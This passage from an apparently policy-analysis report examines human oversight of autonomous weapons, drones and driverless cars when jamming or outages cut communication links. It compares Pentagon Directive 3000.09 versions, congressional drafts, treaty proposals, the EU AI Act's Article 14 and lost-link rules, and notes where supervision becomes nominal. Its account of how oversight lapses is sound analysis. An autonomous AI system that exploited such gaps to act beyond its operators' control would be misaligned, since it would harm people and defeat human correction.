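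Contact is therefore useful even if the machine recognises targets better than its operator. It lets people recall the weapon, correct a mistake before other weapons repeat it, and find out what happened. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, also holds that the preference for a person on the loop is not only a moral one.

The link need not be very good. C4ISRNET's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* describes CODE, an American programme for drones that cooperate under jamming. Its developers had to assume that the drones could send no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a commander. Paul Scharre, who has written a book on autonomous weapons, points out that this could in principle carry snapshots of possible targets. At that rate, the 640-by-480-pixel picture described earlier, compressed to a twentieth of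 its size, would take about two and a half seconds to send. The drone could store the picture and wait for a brief gap in the jamming, although the target might leave first.

Evidence from Ukraine does not fully support Carey's claim that mandatory human approval of every attack is "effectively dead". RUSI's *Episode 128*, a September 2026 podcast with Petraeus, attributes nearly 90% of Russia's killed and wounded on the front line to uncrewed systems. But Petraeus and Flanagan counted only thousands of drones with AI-assisted targeting, compared with millions of remotely controlled ones, which implies that people still choose most targets. They also describe a Ukrainian brigade's assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 that used only uncrewed ground vehicles and drones. Pilots controlled them throughout, and the brigade lost none to jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications.

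One assault can't show that every unit could keep its links, and Petraeus and Flanagan expect the side that waits for approval to lose. Responsible Statecraft notes that fibre-optic cables help only in limited circumstances. Some attacks will therefore be possible only without contact. In those cases, the argument for a tether implies giving up the attack, and whether that is reasonable depends on the target.

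### Radars, vehicles and people

Michael Horowitz, in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, estimates that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. ARI lists Aegis, the Patriot, the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, and Harpy-type loitering munitions. Most of these attack missiles, aircraft or radars. The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons* predicts that autonomous weapons will next move from recognising aircraft to selecting enemy combatants.

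| Target | No civilians expected nearby | Civilians likely nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Military radar that is transmitting | Strongest case for attacking without contact | Only with contact |
| Armoured vehicle | Possible in a small, recently observed area for a short time | Only with contact |
| Person | Only with contact | Only with contact |

A military radar can be recognized by its signal, and few civilian objects transmit anything similar. Suppose that 95% of the signals in a zone that match a known type come from enemy radars, and that a weapon has the same error rates as the software in the white-van example. Of 1,000 such signals, it would attack the sources of 855 that come from enemy radars and two or three that come from other objects. The software is no better than in the earlier example, but it has far fewer harmless objects to mistake for targets. The location still matters, because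 an enemy can put a radar on the roof of an apartment block, and the signal does not show whether there are people underneath.

A radar also has a crew, so attacking it may kill people. Such an attack is easier to justify because the machine does not have to work out who those people are or what they intend. Their presence at a working military radar is usually enough to establish both, although a soldier trying to surrender beside it would be in danger.

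Vehicles are harder cases. A tank has a distinctive shape, but armies and civilians both use trucks and vans, and a farmer's vehicle may look military from above. An armoured vehicle may also be carrying wounded soldiers. Autonomous attacks on vehicles are therefore defensible only for types that civilians don't use, and only where somebody has recently checked for civilians and medical vehicles. A commander could reasonably authorise them in Carey's open fields for an hour, but should not authorise them in the village.

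A person can stop being a lawful target within seconds by dropping a weapon, raising both hands or losing consciousness, so a commander can't determine before launch who will be a lawful target, even by mapping the area. According to Kramer, rights groups and the Red Cross strongly oppose AI weapons without people in the loop, partly because such weapons would leave machines to interpret the law. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) accepts that much human judgement will move into design and policy as weapons become more autonomous, but warns that deliberation disappears at the point of action. It calls for compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds of escalation. The selection of a person to kill is a good candidate for such a checkpoint.

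A serious objection is that armies already kill people they can't see, using artillery shells that nobody can surrender to. Some experts quoted by Kramer argue that weapons with AI are safer than unguided ones because they can look before they strike. But a gunner fires at a chosen place for a reason that applied a minute earlier, while the quadcopters near Bakhmut searched for people nobody had chosen.

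The objection does support a more limited use of AI. A person could choose the target before the link fails, and the software could be allowed to call off the attack but not to pick another target. If it mistakenly detected a surrender, the army would lose a drone and the chance to hit the target. If it missed a real surrender, the attack would go ahead, as it would with a weapon that could not check for one.

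## What do laws and official rules require?

American military policy does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon. Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement, though it doesn't exist. The policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Its central rule is that designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators whenever a weapon uses force (Department of Defense, 2023).

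Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The timing of that judgment also matters for a weapon that may lose contact. If commanders may exercise it before launch, by choosing the type of target, the area and the hours, supervising intent and exceptions can satisfy the directive. If a person must keep exercising judgment until the weapon fires, a jammed weapon could attack only targets that an operator had already picked.

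The 2023 text favours the first reading. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Planning happens before launch, and the matching passage in the 2012 version did not mention planning.

### The missing clause on lost communications

*Semi-autonomous* weapons may attack only targets that an operator has selected. For such weapons on uncrewed platforms, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon would not select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 version does not contain this clause.

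Suppose jamming cuts an armed drone's link after its operator has selected one tank, and then a second tank drives into view. Under the 2012 clause, a semi-autonomous drone could attack the first tank but not the second. The Pentagon could still field a drone designed to choose its own targets, which counted as an autonomous weapon, if three senior officials approved it before development and again before use.

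The 2023 text keeps much of this in another form. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that starts choosing targets when it is jammed has such a mode, so it needs approval. The revision also strictly defines the groups of targets that an operator can select, allowing a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. A drone instructed to attack any tank of a certain model in the field therefore counts as autonomous, however carefully the commander words the instruction.

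The 2023 revision weakened the rule on drones accidentally choosing new targets. The 2012 clause required designers to prevent this when communications failed. The 2023 text requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to "acceptable levels". Both texts list degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure.

| What the drone does after losing contact | 2012 version | 2023 version |
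|---|---|---|
| Attacks the tank the operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attacks the second tank, as its designers intended | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
| Attacks the second tank because of a design error | Breaks the clause on lost communications | Counts as a failure that designers must make acceptably unlikely |
| Cannot finish the attack in the intended time | Must stop or "seek" an operator's input before continuing | Must stop or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |
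| Cannot finish the attack inside the intended area | No specific rule | Must stop or "obtain" an operator's input before continuing |

The small change from "seek" to "obtain" is useful because it settles what a drone must do when it requests input and gets no reply. Under the 2012 version, the drone had arguably sought input, so a lenient reading could have allowed the attack to continue. The drone has not obtained any input, however, so the 2023 version requires it to stop.

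The limit on area is also new. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that it means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". With this change, the directive closely resembles supervision of intent and exceptions. Under the directive, a commander sets the hours and the area, and the weapon refers any attack outside those limits to a human and stops if it gets no answer.

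But a lost link does not by itself trigger any of this. A drone approved as an autonomous weapon may keep attacking throughout an outage if it stays within its time and area limits. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, and both need only match what commanders and operators intend. A commander could allow ten minutes over a single field or two days over a whole district, and the longer period leaves far more time for the instructions to become outdated.

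### Supervisors who need a link

The directive exempts some *operator-supervised* weapons from the senior review. These are autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage. The exemption covers defensive weapons that fire at objects such as missiles and aircraft, not people.

In the 2012 version, these weapons were exempt from senior approval only if they defended a crewed base or platform. Scharre explains that people therefore had physical control of the weapon and could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend a base remotely over a network, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. For example, Scharre says that putting an Aegis system on an uncrewed vessel would have needed senior approval under the 2012 version but no longer does.

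A distant supervisor can stop such a weapon only while the link works. Suppose a gun on an uncrewed boat misidentifies a civilian helicopter as an attacker while an enemy is jamming the area. The operator may see the helicopter on another radar and recognize the error, but cannot stop the gun. The gun still counts as operator-supervised because the definition depends on its design, not on whether anyone can reach it at that moment. Under the exemption, no senior official has to ask about outages before the Navy uses the gun, though ordinary testing and legal reviews still apply.

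The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version drops that restriction from the waiver paragraph, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. There is little public evidence of how strictly officials apply the process. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to go through it, and an official who in 2023 declined to discuss individual weapons.

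### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Previously, a version could remain in force for up to ten years.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update, and so whether the clause on lost communications will return.

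The memorandum does not mention lost links, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's actions and their results and can "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a jammed drone. If the definition applies at every moment, it rules out attacks while a drone is out of contact. But if it applies to a weapon's service life as a whole, commanders could satisfy it by reading the drone's records after each flight and changing its limits. Correcting a machine afterward is reasonable when it surveys pipelines, but after an attack it does not help the people already hit.

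The same list requires AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Commanders can meet this requirement before launch, so an update that gave more weight to steering than to correction would suit supervision by intent. An update that gave more weight to correction would restrict it.

### What Congress may add

Congress has considered stricter rules in the defence bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but add more specific requirements:

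- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene or end its operation.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The first two requirements are hard to combine with an attack during jamming, because an operator can't take manual control when the link is dead. Much would depend on whether lawyers apply them to the weapon's equipment or to each attack. A drone with a radio, a stop command and a manual mode would always meet the equipment requirements, but if the rules applied to each attack, it would have to stop attacking when it lost contact.

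The other two would make it easier to find supervision that is only nominal. Near misses are especially valuable because they can show that operators often intervene too late, even if nobody has been hurt yet. But somebody has to test the weapons and study the records, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which the bill would put in charge of checking these weapons, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

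The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. But it would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could matter a great deal for weapons supervised by intent, because most of the human judgment happens during planning. If software drafts the target list and the commander signs it without checking, a rule that covers only the weapon will not address the problem.

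Neither version was law when the bill left committee. The debate was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

### Judgment or control?

International talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2013, and one of the main disputes is whether to use the word "judgment", which the United States prefers, or to require "meaningful human control", as many other countries want. Human Rights Watch noticed that the 2023 directive deleted several references to control. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner".

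Human Rights Watch prefers the term "control" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. For example, a commander who carefully chose a drone's area and hours has exercised judgment, but if the link fails, the commander can no longer intervene when an ambulance enters the area. Limits set in advance are also a form of control, but a treaty would have to settle whether they are enough to make that control *meaningful*.

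Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic propose a treaty that would ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody can use them without such control. Many states and the International Committee of the Red Cross support some or all of these measures. By early 2023, more than 70 countries considered a new treaty necessary, but the United States wanted voluntary commitments instead.

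The second ban would set the clearest rule for a weapon out of contact. It would forbid a jammed drone from selecting a person to attack, however small its area or short its time limit. The 2023 directive has no such ban. It excludes weapons that target people from its exemption for defensive systems, but officials may still approve them after a senior review. For weapons that attack radars or tanks, the treaty would allow more supervision by intent, depending on how negotiators defined meaningful control.

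On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, so the decision places no new duty on commanders today. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

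A useful text would need a rule for lost contact, because without one both sides could sign it and keep their own interpretations. The rule could be structured like the 2012 clause, which named the event and listed what the weapon must not do next. An inspector can switch off a drone's radio and test whether it attacks a new target, which is much easier than testing whether its commander exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

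### Article 14 and its stop button

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to keep essential services safe, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output, and bring it to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

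Article 14 does not mention lost links, and an operator who has lost contact with a machine can't use its stop button. But the level of oversight must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A maker could therefore argue that a machine which enters a safe state by itself when contact fails offers the same protection. A vehicle in open water might surface, for example. The argument would be weak for a machine that kept working through a long outage and could harm people, because nobody could override it while it was in use.

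The article requires a person to approve each action in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have verified it separately, with some exceptions for police and border work. The drafters evidently saw approval of each action as a special safeguard rather than what human oversight normally means.

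Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Investigators could use those logs to compare what a supervisor received with what the supervisor did.

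None of these duties is in effect yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or civil aircraft, but EU officials must take it into account when they write the separate rules for those industries.

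### Rules for the air and the road

Aviation rules deal with lost links more directly. Under the American guidance for air traffic controllers described earlier, each crewless aircraft is expected to have a planned route and procedure for a lost link. Supervision by intent fits this guidance well, because the operator decides in advance what the aircraft will do and the aircraft does it without further instructions.

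The guidance protects other aircraft by making the flight predictable. It does not require anyone to show that the mission is still worthwhile, and doesn't need to, because a controller only has to know where the aircraft is going. The same procedure would be inadequate for an armed drone, which could follow its published route and still attack the wrong vehicle.

California's rules for driverless cars mostly regulate the company. They allow supervision by exception, in which the car drives itself and refers unusual cases to a remote assistant. People outside the car must meet the rules' deadlines, which are 30 seconds to answer first responders and two minutes to direct cars out of a closed area.

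Those deadlines are useful because an inspector can check them with a clock, and they push the company to keep enough staff on duty. But meeting the second one requires a working link to the cars. In a power cut that disables phone masts, a company could answer every call from the fire brigade in ten seconds and still be unable to move the cars. To cover this case, a rule would have to specify what the car does by itself, for example that it leaves the junction before it stops to wait.

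### Would any of these rules expose nominal supervision?

| Rule | Mainly regulates | Does supervising intent and exceptions satisfy it? | Would it expose nominal supervision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Design, testing and approval | Yes, with senior approval if the weapon selects its own targets | Partly, before the weapon enters service |
| Senate committee's draft | Design and record-keeping | Unclear for attacks without contact | Yes, if the records survive and someone reads them |
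| Treaty proposed by Human Rights Watch | Which weapons states may have and use | No for attacks on people, unclear for other targets | Depends on how negotiators define meaningful control |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Design | Probably, if the machine makes itself safe when contact fails | Partly, with the logs required by other articles |
| American lost-link guidance for aircraft | Operator's procedures | Yes | No |
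| California's rules for driverless cars | Company's operations | Yes | Partly, through response times |

Design rules are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can check before anyone uses a machine that it has a stop command and that trained operators understand the screen. The 2023 directive goes a little further by requiring officials to verify, before a weapon enters service, that its controls, training and tactics "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment under the law of war. A demanding official could use this requirement to run the counterfactual test, by giving crews realistic but mistaken targets over a jammed link and counting how many attacks they stop, but a less demanding official could accept a demonstration over a perfect link.

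The directive also calls for monitoring once a weapon is in service, to detect changes in the system and its surroundings that make more testing necessary. It does not require anyone to measure how often operators change an outcome, so a crew could approve every target the software proposed for a year without breaking any of the directive's rules on design or testing.

Rules for operators deal more directly with daily work, but they can reward speed over accuracy. Someone can meet a 30-second deadline with a wrong answer. If the law set a similar deadline for remote assistants who advise cars, a company could meet it by having them approve every request immediately.

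A regulator could fill the gap with a fairly simple requirement that operators report how many requests the machine sent, how many answers arrived in time, how many of those answers changed what it did, and what it did while out of contact. The Senate draft would supply some of this information for weapons, and California already collects some for cars. If a fleet sent 10,000 requests in a year, 9,000 answers arrived in time and only 20 of those changed the outcome, the regulator would have good reason to send in some planted test cases.
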